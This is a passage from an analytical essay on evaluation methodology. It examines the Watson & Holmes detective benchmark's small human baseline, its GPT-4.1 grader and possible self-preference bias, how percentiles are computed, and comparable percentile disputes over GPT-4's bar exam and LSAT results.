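The students' main advantage was that they could write down a suspicion at the third location and check it at the tenth, and they only had to change the answers that new evidence affected. It's less clear that seeing their earlier answers helped, because people can get attached to their first theory. A model that starts afresh each time can't get stuck in this way, although it may abandon a good idea for no reason. A simple check would be to run the models again with their earlier answers and notes.

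The models' main advantage was that they could fully reread the text. In a typical case, the 16 prompts that require answers contain about 29,000 words of story in total, ten times the length of the case. A person would need nearly two hours to read that much. Students had to rely on memory, notes and quick looks back through the slides. Models also don't get tired, though spreading the cases over separate sessions will have limited the students' tiredness.

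The instructions may have mattered more than either of these. The prompts told models to make their best guess if uncertain. The experimenter encouraged students to combine new clues with old ones, but Leelawat and Griffin wonder whether more discussion of answers and grading after the practice case would have taught them to score better early on. The scores suggest that this matters, because GPT-5's lead over the best student was much smaller at the end of a case (2.41 to 2.30) than averaged over all stages (1.79 to 1.29). About four-fifths of its overall lead therefore comes from the stages before the solution.

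Some of this early lead is probably real skill. Where GPT-5 did especially well after the introduction alone, the two researchers found bold inferences supported by several slight clues that people easily miss. But a cautious student who writes little until they have seen more evidence also loses points at these stages. Giving the students the models' "best guess" instruction and showing them how early answers are marked would help to separate the effects of skill and caution.

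### What published standards recommend

Human baselines (the human scores that researchers compare models with) are often poorly documented. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes well-known comparisons in which researchers did not report how many people took part or how they recruited them. One claim that a model classified images better than humans was based on a comparison with a single person.

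Cowley and colleagues recommend matching the trials that people and machines attempt, and removing human limitations that the study isn't meant to test. In their own experiment, people learned a new category of object from one example. The experiment used computer-generated shapes that nobody had seen before, and showed blurred reminder images so that the task didn't become a memory test. The slide deck in Watson & Holmes also keeps the task from becoming a memory test, and the students and models got the same cases and questions. Cowley and colleagues also advise researchers to run a pilot, and to randomise the order of trials in case people improve or tire. Leelawat and Griffin don't say whether all the students took the cases in the same order. If they did, practice effects would be mixed up with the difficulty of particular cases.

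McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. Its rules on human baselines apply just as well to detective stories. A report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group. It should also give human scores with a measure of uncertainty, explain how the researchers got people to perform well, and describe any important differences between the human and AI tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on human baselines by Wei and co-authors for several of these points and for the advice to choose the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

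By these standards, Watson & Holmes is well reported but has a weak sample. Leelawat and Griffin give every player's scores, describe recruitment and pay, print their prompts and estimate the uncertainty in their percentiles. However, they report no power calculation, and all five participants came from one department. With only five people, the uncertainty is so large that GPT-4.1 could fall almost anywhere in the human range.

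Other recent studies have used more people. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of models' cognitive abilities, recruited 36 participants in three groups of twelve: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. With several groups, readers can see how much a model's rank depends on the people it is compared with. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gave 50 people the same instructions as the models in a one-hour live competition. Its conditions were not identical either, since people played a graphical version of the task and models played a text version.

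In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify which population a model is supposed to resemble. They also distinguish "human-level" performance, which means matching or beating people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which means showing similar patterns of errors and uncertainty. A percentile on Watson & Holmes supports only a claim of human-level performance, because GPT-5 could reach the 98th percentile while making mistakes that no student would make.

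Human participants can also reveal faults in the test. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine existing benchmarks, and the participants' answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. On a benchmark that asks whether a comment is supportive, agreement was 45%, below chance. Those questions were more subjective than a murder case with a fixed solution. Still, if all five students and the best models missed the same element of an official answer, the case could be at fault.

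The obvious way to improve Watson & Holmes is to recruit more people, but at an hour per case this gets expensive. If thirty people each did the practice case and three others, the study would need 120 sessions, twice as many as the original. About eight people would do each of the other cases, but each person's score would be based on only about ten questions and depend heavily on luck, as in DetectBench. Ten people could do all twelve cases in the same 120 sessions. That is probably better for calculating percentiles, which depend on how much individuals differ as well as on their average.

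## Grading free-text answers

A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but written answers need a marker who can judge them, and markers disagree. Written answers are still worth the trouble in a test of reasoning, because a marker can give credit for a partial explanation and the solver has no list of options to exploit. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that it is often possible to answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question, presumably because the options give the answer away. When models had to write their own answers, several changed rank significantly. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade written law answers, cites a similar case, in which GPT-4 placed at about the 62nd percentile on the American bar exam overall but at about the 42nd on the essays.

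Marking the answers by hand would take a long time. A solver in Watson & Holmes gives about 590 answers, and the five students and all the model runs with the standard prompt gave roughly 22,000 in total. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 180 hours to mark them. People are also inconsistent. Nagl describes 15 scripts from a German mock law exam, each marked by 15 or 16 people on a scale from 0 to 18. On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.5 points apart. Answers to a detective case should be easier to mark, because they are short and have an official solution.

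Graders also choose how much of a response to mark. WORTH requires models to explain their reasoning, but Zou and Xu score only the clue sentences and culprits the models choose. Honkaku Bench, another detective test, marks the whole chain of reasoning. Leelawat and Griffin marked the written answer but not the reasoning behind it.

### The scale and the four measures

Leelawat and Griffin replaced the board game's right-or-wrong marking with four levels:

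- 0: nothing in the answer is correct, or the answer is misleading or nonsensical.
- 1: some elements are correct, but most are missing or wrong.
- 2: most elements are correct, but some are missing or wrong.
- 3: every element is present and correct.

The instantaneous score is the mark at one stage of a case. The progressive score is the average of the instantaneous scores over all stages, and the final score is the instantaneous score at the end. The overall score is the mean of the progressive and final scores, so it rewards solving a case both completely and early.

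Suppose that Mrs Harrow's missing watch were a case with an introduction and three locations, which makes four stages. The official answer is that Dunn took the watch, using the spare key, which he slipped off its nail while bringing in the coal. That answer has three elements: the thief, the key and how he got it. Here are three solvers:

| Solver | Introduction | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Progressive | Final | Overall |
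| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.88 |
| Cora | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Ada first blames a burglar, then names Dunn, then adds the key and finally the coal. Cora guesses Dunn and the key immediately but never works out how he got the key. She still outscores Ben, who solves the case. The final score is therefore the better measure for anyone who only cares whether a solver eventually solves the case.

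The last answer counts twice, once as the final score and once as a stage of the progressive score. With four stages, it accounts for 62.5% of the overall score. In a typical Watson & Holmes case with 16 stages, it accounts for about 53%, and each earlier answer for about 3%.

### How the automated grader works

Leelawat and Griffin used GPT-4.1 to mark the answers. To test whether it could do this, they wrote a set of sample answers, which five people marked independently. The markers had two or three example answers at each level for every question. GPT-4.1 then marked the same answers with five versions of its prompt, which the researchers call modes. They compared marks by how often two markers gave exactly the same mark and by the root-mean-square (RMS) difference, which gives extra weight to large disagreements.

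| Comparison | What the prompt added or changed | Exact agreement | RMS difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human with human | | 88.6% | 0.40 |
| Mode 1 with human | Marking scheme and marked examples | 86.5% | 0.40 |
| Mode 2 with human | The same in a different order | 85.2% | 0.44 |
| Mode 3 with human | Mode 1 without the case solution | 85.5% | 0.43 |
| Mode 4 with human | A rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote first | 86.8% | 0.41 |
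| Mode 5 with human | The same, but written without the case solution | 87.4% | 0.41 |

They chose mode 5. If GPT-4.1 and a human marker never differed by three levels, the two figures for mode 5 imply that they differed by one level on about 11% of answers and by two levels on between 1% and 2%. Two human markers differed almost as often.

In mode 5, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric for each question, based on the official answer and the marked examples. The rubric defines all four levels for that question and covers awkward cases such as aliases and spelling mistakes. GPT-4.1 then marks every answer to the question against this rubric. The general scale doesn't define the "elements" of a particular answer, so a model that marks thousands of answers in separate prompts could divide the same official answer differently each time. Writing the rubric first means the official answer is divided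 only once. Leaving out the case solution may have helped because it is a 600-word account of Holmes's reasoning, and a rubric based on it could include details the question doesn't ask for.

Nagl's survey finds that marking criteria written for the specific task do more than anything else to bring model graders into line with human ones, but that rubrics written by models tend to be worse than those written by experts. In Watson & Holmes the benefit was tiny. Mode 5 beat mode 1 by 0.9 points on exact agreement and was slightly worse on RMS difference. Leelawat and Griffin don't say how many sample answers they used, but even with 500, each percentage would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so mode 5 may not be the best. It would be worth having a person check the rubrics, since there are only 37.

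### Does the validation hold up?

Raw agreement can overstate how reliable a grader is, because two markers will sometimes agree by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that experts had compared, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 83% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.45. Kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

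After this correction, the Watson & Holmes grader, GPT-4.1, is still nearly as good as another person, at least on the sample answers. If those answers were spread evenly over the four levels, chance agreement would be 25%, and kappa would be 0.83 for the grader and 0.85 for the human markers. If 70% of the answers were at one level and 10% at each of the others, kappa would be 0.74 and 0.76.

The weak point is that the experimenters wrote the answers themselves, so the agreement figures don't cover answers from models and students. Someone trying to write an answer worth 1 will probably write a clear 1, whereas models and students hedge, ramble, or get the method right and the murderer wrong.

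In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked model-written answers from a Polish exam for a public-procurement appeals board far more generously than the human committee did. Nagl reports that GPT-4o, despite having the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave three draft judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The sample is small and consists of long legal documents, which are rather different, but a similar mistake is possible in a detective case. A grader that counts correct elements could give a 2 to an answer that names the right weapon and motive but the wrong killer.

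Writing style is probably a smaller problem. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that style strongly affected models' marks on essays but had much less effect in mathematics and programming, where a grader can verify the answer. Detective answers are free prose, but a grader can check them against an official solution. Length also seems to matter little now. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of their 21 judges, although they tested this only on pairs of answers.

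### GPT-4.1 marking its own answers

GPT-4.1 graded its own answers and those of 11 other OpenAI models among the 22 models tested. The five highest results all came from OpenAI models, so any grading bias towards OpenAI's prose would raise the top of the trend.

There is good evidence that models can be biased in this way. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) compared model and human marks for olympiad mathematics proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the human marks but clearly favoured answers by OpenAI models. Claude 3.7 also favoured them, by 8.1%, whereas OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points. It is therefore hard to guess the direction of a grader's bias from who made the grader.

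Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied grading against a rubric, which is closer to how Watson & Holmes is graded. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of other models' verdicts justified, after allowing for its general strictness. They didn't test GPT-4.1, but this result gives an idea of how much self-preference might affect the scores. Four points in 100 is 0.12 on the 0 to 3 scale. Subtracting that from both models' overall scores would lower GPT-5 only from the 98th percentile to about the 96th, but GPT-4.1 from the 53rd to about the 38th.

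Some of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers is really uncertainty. When a judge has got a question wrong itself, it may not know which answer is better and may pick its own by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer and checking how often the judge still preferred it. This control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference in their reproductions of four earlier studies. The Watson & Holmes grader should be less uncertain than those judges because it has the official answer.

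People could settle the question by marking real answers without knowing who wrote them. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, provide the method. They collected human ratings for 5,364 answers from nine models and fitted a regression that predicts a judge's score from the human score, with extra terms for the judge's own answers and those of its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families. Adapted to Watson & Holmes, the regression would be:

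grader's mark = a + b × human mark + c (if a model wrote it) + d (if an OpenAI model wrote it) + e (if GPT-4.1 wrote it)

If c is clearly above zero, the grader gives higher marks to model prose than to students' prose of the same quality. The terms d and e measure any further bonus for OpenAI's models and for GPT-4.1 itself. At least two people should mark each answer, because errors in the human marks can make the grader seem to over-mark the better writers.

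Detecting a bias of 0.1 would take about 260 answers from each of four groups: students, other developers' models, OpenAI's other models and GPT-4.1. This assumes that grader and human marks differ about as much as they did on the sample answers. The real number is somewhat higher because answers to the same question aren't fully independent. At 30 seconds an answer, each marker would need about nine hours, compared with the 60 hours the experimenter spent on the students' sessions.

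A second test would isolate the effect of style. A model could rewrite the students' answers in its own prose, and people could confirm that the content had not changed. If GPT-4.1 then gave the rewritten answers higher marks than the originals, it would be rewarding the wording. This is a realistic possibility, because *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies style as one of the factors that influence self-preference.

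Marking everything again with a newer model from another developer would be cheaper still. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. A panel of models from different developers would reduce bias further, though Pombal and colleagues found that some bias remains. Running GPT-4.1 twice would not help, since a biased grader can give the same marks each time.

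Developers also update hosted models, sometimes without announcing it, and eventually withdraw them. Researchers who want to follow a trend for several years should therefore keep all the answers and regrade them whenever the grader changes.

### Why nobody can score 3

An overall score of 3 would require a complete and correct answer right after the introduction. Most questions depend on clues from several locations, so even a perfect reasoner will lose marks early on. Suppose each location supplies the clue to one element of the answer in the case of the missing watch. Ada's scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are then the best anyone can get without guessing, and the ceiling for the case is 2.25.

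Leelawat and Griffin estimated the ceiling for the whole test by taking the highest overall score that any student or model run had achieved on each question and averaging these scores over the 37 questions. The result, 2.45, is a lower bound on the highest achievable score, because these scores have all been achieved and a future solver may do better.

Luck also raises the estimate, however. There are only two lodgers, so a solver could guess Dunn after the introduction and finish with 2.38, a higher score than the evidence supports. Taking the best of more than 30 attempts at each question will pick up lucky guesses like this, along with any overly generous marks from GPT-4.1. A perfect reasoner with average luck might therefore score somewhat below 2.45.

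The best model, o3-pro, scored 2.14, so it had 0.31 left to gain. This is less than half of its 0.69 lead over GPT-4.1, so the test could not measure an equally large lead over o3-pro. The remaining 0.31 is also less than twice the uncertainty of a single run (0.17), which makes it hard to tell the best models apart.

If each new frontier release closed half of the remaining gap to the ceiling, the gains would be 0.16, then 0.08, then 0.04, which would look like a slowdown on a chart even if the models were improving as fast as ever. Extending a straight line through the earlier scores would overstate future gains, because the line soon passes the ceiling, which Leelawat and Griffin expect models to reach by the end of 2026. Rescaling scores by their distance from the ceiling can correct for some of the compression, but the result depends heavily on where the ceiling is. For o3-pro, the ratio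 of the score achieved to the score still available is 6.9 if the ceiling is 2.45 and 4.7 if it is 2.60. Adding harder cases would be a better solution.

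## Turning scores into human percentiles

The Watson & Holmes percentiles compare models with five students, whose overall scores were 1.80, 1.61, 1.55, 1.29 and 0.89. Leelawat and Griffin fitted a normal distribution to these scores and used it to calculate each model's percentile.

The five students' scores add up to 7.14, so the mean is 1.428. Their distances from the mean are 0.372, 0.182, 0.122, −0.138 and −0.538. The squares of these distances add up to 0.495, and dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.315. GPT-5 scored 2.10, which is 0.672, or 2.14 standard deviations, above the mean. On a normal curve, 98.4% of people fall below that point, which puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile. GPT-4.1 (1.45) is 0.07 standard deviations above the mean, at the 53rd percentile, and GPT-4o (1.10) is 1.04 standard deviations below the mean, at the 15th. All three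 match the published figures.

With so few people, one student can change the percentiles a lot. The weakest student scored 0.89, far below the other four. Without that student, the mean rises to 1.56 and the standard deviation falls to 0.18. GPT-4.1 then drops from the 53rd percentile to the 27th, and GPT-4o from the 15th to the 1st. If the best student is left out instead, GPT-4.1 rises to the 66th. GPT-5 stays at the 97th or above whichever student is left out, because it scored well above all five.

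### The same scores by other methods

Dividing by five gives the spread of these five students' scores. To estimate the spread of the population they came from, statisticians usually divide by one less than the sample size, which here is four. The scores generally lie closer to their own mean than to the population's mean, so dividing by five underestimates the population's spread on average. Dividing by four gives a standard deviation of 0.352 and puts GPT-5 at the 97th percentile.

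This is still too generous, because it treats the mean and standard deviation as known exactly. Neuropsychologists often have the same problem when they compare one patient with a handful of healthy people. A common solution is Crawford and Howell's modified t-test. *A taste for words and sounds* uses it to study a person who experiences tastes on hearing words, and explains that the ordinary method exaggerates how unusual the individual is when the comparison group has fewer than 50 people. *Disentangling interoception* applies the test to stroke patients, using norms from about five people, the same number as in Watson & Holmes.

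The test divides the individual's distance from the mean by a larger number than the standard deviation:

t = (score − mean) / (standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n))

Here n is the number of people. For GPT-5, this is 0.672 / (0.352 × 1.095) = 1.74. On a Student t distribution with n − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal curve, this value falls at the 92nd percentile. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a 2026 study of people who have difficulty recognising faces, interprets such a percentile as the proportion of the population expected to score lower. A sixth student recruited in the same way would therefore have about a 92% chance of scoring below GPT-5.

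| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal curve, dividing by five (published) | 15 | 53 | 98 |
| Normal curve, dividing by four | 18 | 52 | 97 |
| Student t | 22 | 52 | 92 |
| Share of the five students beaten | 20 | 40 | 100 |

The method hardly changes the percentile for GPT-4.1, whose score is close to the mean. It changes GPT-5's percentile the most, from "top 2%" to "top 8%" on the same data.

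The t figure may be slightly low, because it implies that about 3% of students would score above 2.45, which is roughly the ceiling of the test. But five scores are too few to check whether the population follows a bell curve. If a few students are exceptionally good at these cases, the true percentile could be lower than 92. I'd treat 92 as the better single estimate.

### How many people does "top 5%" need?

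A researcher can also estimate a percentile without assuming a bell curve, by counting how many people the model beats. A model at the 50th percentile has a 0.5 chance of beating one randomly chosen person and a 0.5^5, or about 3%, chance of beating five out of five. At the 55th percentile, the chance of beating all five is 5%. So if a model beats all five people, we can say with 95% confidence that it is at the 55th percentile or higher. For a model that beats all n people, the lower limit is 0.05^(1/n).

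The comparison with five students shows little more than that GPT-5 is better than the typical student of this kind. Four students would not have been enough to show this, since 0.05 to the power 1/4 is 0.47, which is below 0.5.

The same formula gives the number of people needed for a stronger claim. To support a claim of "top 5%", the test needs enough people that a model at the 95th percentile would have at most a 5% chance of beating them all. With n people, that chance is 0.95 to the power n, so the test needs at least 59 people. The table also gives the experimenter's time, at about twelve hours per person.

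| Claim | People the model must beat, with no losses | Experimenter's time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top half | 5 | 60 hours |
| Top quarter | 11 | 130 hours |
| Top 14% | 20 | 240 hours |
| Top 10% | 29 | 350 hours |
| Top 5% | 59 | 710 hours |
| Top 1% | 299 | 3,600 hours |

Ten people who each did all twelve cases, the cheaper design suggested earlier, could support the 74th percentile at best.

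Fifty-nine people are enough only if the model beats all of them, and a model that really is at the 98th percentile has only a 30% chance of doing so (0.98 to the power 59). If one person beats the model, the study needs 93 people to support the same claim, and if two do, it needs 124. To have about an 80% chance of showing that a 98th-percentile model is in the top 5%, a study needs roughly 230 people, of whom up to six could beat the model. That many isn't realistic for Watson & Holmes, where each case takes an hour, but it might be for a test with shorter stories that people can take online without an experimenter.

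Assuming that human scores follow a bell curve allows a stronger claim from a small sample. A standard method puts a lower limit on a percentile when the mean and standard deviation both come from a small sample. With the five students, it gives GPT-5 a 95% lower limit of about the 71st percentile. That is 16 percentile points higher than counting alone can establish, but still far short of showing that the model is in the top 5%.

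### The published confidence intervals

Leelawat and Griffin estimated the uncertainty in their percentiles with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation many times on samples drawn with replacement from the original data. For the students, each sample is five draws from the original five, so one student might appear twice and another not at all. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval. They resampled the students, the 37 questions and the five runs of each model separately, and then all three together.

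| What they resampled | GPT-5 (estimate: 98) | GPT-4.1 (estimate: 53) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 93–100 | 1–82 |
| Questions | 90–100 | 34–71 |
| Runs | 96–98 | 45–61 |
| All three | 86–100 | 0–91 |

They conclude that the students and the questions contribute about equally to the uncertainty, and that the runs contribute less. That is fair for GPT-5, but for GPT-4.1 the interval from resampling students is more than twice as wide as the one from resampling questions, and it covers most of the human range. We can't tell from the data whether GPT-4.1 is a poor, average or good solver.

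The question intervals are narrower than I expected. The choice of questions gives a model's score a standard error of 0.15, which on its own would spread GPT-4.1 from about the 19th percentile to the 84th. The intervals are probably narrower because the bootstrap used the same resampled questions for the students and the model. A harder set lowers everyone's score, so the model's rank moves less than its score does, which is an advantage of percentiles.

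Run-to-run variation matters more for the other models, which the researchers ran only once. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.66, which they put at the 77th percentile. A single run has a standard deviation of 0.08, enough to place the model anywhere from about the 59th percentile to the 89th. Percentile differences between mid-ranking models in their table may therefore reflect only run-to-run variation.

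The bigger problem is that a bootstrap works poorly with five people. It can only reuse the observed scores, so no resample can contain a score above 1.80 or below 0.89. Even the least favourable draw for GPT-5, with the best student four times and the weakest once, puts it at the 91st percentile. The bootstrap therefore cannot produce a result near the 71st percentile, which the standard small-sample method does not rule out. The lower end of the published interval of 86 to 100 is probably too high, even though that interval includes the uncertainty from questions and runs and the 71 does not.

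Voncken, Albers and Timmerman (2018), in *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores*, argue for including the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of people. *Proposed reporting standards for percentile norms in neuropsychology*, a web page by Crawford and colleagues, offers free programs that estimate both a percentile rank and an interval for it. Leelawat and Griffin deserve credit for publishing intervals, since most comparisons between models and people give a single number.

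The "top 14%" in their conclusion is the lower end of the full interval, but the starting point they compare it with, the lower quartile, is a best estimate. Being equally cautious about the starting point would make the rise in percentile look much less certain. GPT-4o beat one of the five students, and from that count alone we can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that it is as high as the 66th percentile.

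The rise in scores is more certain than the percentiles because it doesn't depend on the students. GPT-5 scored 1.00 higher than GPT-4o on the same questions, about four times the standard error of the difference. A different human curve would change the models' percentiles but not their order.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A percentile based on a large comparison group can still mislead if it is the wrong group. A well-known example is GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. The exam is marked out of 400, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays, and the most common pass mark is 270. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 and said this was in the top 10% of test takers.

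Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where GPT-4's 90th percentile came from. In its technical report, OpenAI explained how it had calculated percentiles for other exams but gave no source for this one. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The only explanation Martínez found was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the test, which mentioned a chart from "a recent exam administration". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart was for the February 2019 exam in Illinois.

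Most people take the bar exam in July. February attracts those who failed in July and are trying again. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. In the charts Martínez used, the median February score was about 264, below the usual pass mark, compared with about 282 in July. He recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

| Comparison group | Overall | Multiple choice | Essays |
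| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The model's answers and marks are the same in every row.

We can calculate GPT-4's percentile among candidates who passed from its percentile among first-time candidates. Of the first-time candidates, 62% score below GPT-4 and 31% score below the pass mark of 270. So 69% pass, and 31% (62 − 31) pass but score below GPT-4, which is 45% of those who pass. Martínez gives 45 in his results and 48 in his abstract. In his table, 48 is the percentile for a score of 300, so the abstract probably uses a rounded score.

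He also had to assume a normal distribution, since nobody publishes the scores of first-time candidates. He took the mean from official data and inferred the standard deviation from New York's pass rate. Leelawat and Griffin also assumed a normal distribution, but a mean based on a national exam is far more reliable than one based on five people.

Two of the original researchers, Katz and Bommarito, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set back law students' learning. Neither point addresses the objection about repeaters, and I think Martínez is clearly right about that. In their defence, the percentile was never central to their paper. The abstract of the published version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024),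 reports a score of about 297 and says that this is enough to pass in every state that uses the exam, but doesn't mention a percentile. The pass mark is a fixed standard, so that claim doesn't depend on who else sat the exam.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. First-time candidates are a sensible choice for comparing GPT-4 with law graduates. The people who passed are the right group for comparing it with lawyers, but Martínez points out that this group is flawed too, because candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark and many may have stopped preparing once they felt sure of passing.

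The same arithmetic applies to Watson & Holmes. If Leelawat and Griffin had compared the models only with above-average students, GPT-5 would fall only from the 98th percentile to the 97th, but GPT-4.1 would fall from the 53rd to the 6th. Advertising to a mystery-fiction club, for example, could easily have produced such a group. Their paper's conclusion describes the population as computer science undergraduates at a leading university, and any report of the percentile should include that description.

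### Perfect scores on the LSAT

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a multiple-choice test of reasoning and reading, has a full distribution of real human scores, which Watson & Holmes lacks. The *LSAT Percentile Table* from LSAC, the council that runs the test, gives the percentage of scores below each mark from 120 to 180 over the testing years 2023 to 2026, so scores can be converted to percentiles without assuming a bell curve. The table counts scores, not people, so candidates who take the test several times presumably appear several times.

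Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models the 77 questions of the April 2025 test, which came out after every model's training cutoff. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 correctly, which earns the maximum score of 180. GPT-5 missed one question but also gets 180, because the conversion allows for a mistake. A score of 180 is at the 99.85th percentile, so about one test score in 700 is that high.

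For models from 2025, then, the LSAT percentile has stopped measuring progress. Ku also ran the models on 1,037 questions from ten older tests, and the order changed:

| Model | April 2025 test (77 questions) | Older tests (1,037 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77 | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76 | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 98.6% |
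| QwQ-32B | 71 | 93.2% |

The model with the perfect score came fifth of these six on the longer test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from fifth to second. Models could have seen the older questions in training, but Ku found little difference between scores on the two sets, so memory probably isn't the explanation. Luck is a better explanation, since a model that gets 97.2% of questions right has about an 11% chance of getting 77 in a row, and one that gets 98.8% right has a 39% chance. With two other prompts, Kimi K2 Thinking missed one question on one and three on the other, while DeepSeek-R1 got everything right both times.

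Percentiles flatten out on the LSAT well before a perfect score, as they do on Watson & Holmes. Raising a score from 150 to 160 moves a candidate from the 37th percentile to the 71st, but raising it from 170 to 180 moves them only from the 94th to just under the 100th.

Percentiles can obscure large differences in ability near the top of the scale. GPT-5 missed about 47 of the 1,037 older LSAT questions with thinking turned off and about 12 with it on, a fourfold reduction in errors. But a candidate who gets 95% of the questions right is probably already in the top few percent, so error rates or the number of missed questions are more informative here.

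A narrower comparison group can spread the top scores out again. A score of 174 is higher than 98% of LSAT scores, but it is the median among students admitted to Harvard Law School, according to Ku, so it is higher than only about half of theirs. No comparison group can separate models that have reached the maximum score.

LSAT percentiles also shift when the group of test takers changes. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had scored 149, at the 40th percentile, and GPT-4 had scored 163, at the 88th. In LSAC's current table, 149 is at the 33rd percentile and 163 at the 80th, because the people now taking the test score higher. A chart that combined the 2023 percentiles with current percentiles for new models would therefore make the older models look better than they should and understate the progress since. Keeping the scores and converting them all with a single table avoids this problem.

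## Choosing which model releases to plot, and dating them

A progress chart plots scores against release dates, so its slope depends on which releases the researcher includes. Researchers usually plot every release, only frontier releases (models that scored higher than every earlier model), or only each company's main models.

Plotting every release would pull down a line meant to show what the best AI can do, because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which scored 2.10, 1.30 and 0.87 overall on Watson & Holmes. GPT-5 nano did worse than GPT-4o (1.10), a model 15 months older. Another small model, o3-mini, scored 0.62. The small models' scores are still useful to someone who wants a cheap model.

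Here are the slopes of straight lines through four selections from the same results. They use the corrected dates given below and exclude Mistral 7B because its listed date belongs to an earlier version.

| Models plotted | Number | Gain in overall score per year | Line's height on 7 August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All releases | 21 | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| All except small versions | 12 | 0.73 | 1.87 |
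| Main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Frontier releases | 4 | 0.99 | 2.31 |

Including small models makes the line slightly flatter and much lower. On the published human curve, a score of 1.50 is at the 59th percentile and 1.87 is at the 92nd. The frontier line is the steepest. It ends above every model's score because it extends two months past the last frontier release, o3-pro.

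Plotting only the main models also involves judgement. The table lists nine models and omits o3-pro as a variant of o3, but including it raises the slope from 0.62 to 0.69.

A record on a frontier chart can depend on luck. GPT-5, the study's main reasoning model, scored 0.04 less than o3-pro, so it doesn't count as a frontier release. But o3-pro's score comes from one run, and GPT-5's is the average of five. Given the run-to-run variation, there is roughly a one in three chance that GPT-5 is actually better.

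A frontier chart can also include only the models someone tested. Watson & Holmes includes neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor GPT-4.5, though both set records among completion models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale combining scores from many benchmarks. A line for the best completion models can therefore use only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and, once its label is corrected, DeepSeek-V3, and may miss gains made between those releases.

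### Four ways to prepare the same data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared each dataset in four ways to check that its conclusions didn't depend on the method of preparation.

- "SOTA on release" (state of the art) keeps only frontier releases. This is Epoch AI's usual method, and it keeps out small models.
- "Named releases" keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and drops minor variants. A disappointing flagship stays in, so the chart doesn't consist only of successes.
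- "Daily max" gives every day the best score available on that day. A month with three releases then counts no more than a month with none.
- "Daily interpolated" also gives every day a score, but draws a straight line from each record to the next. Epoch AI's reason for this is that more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

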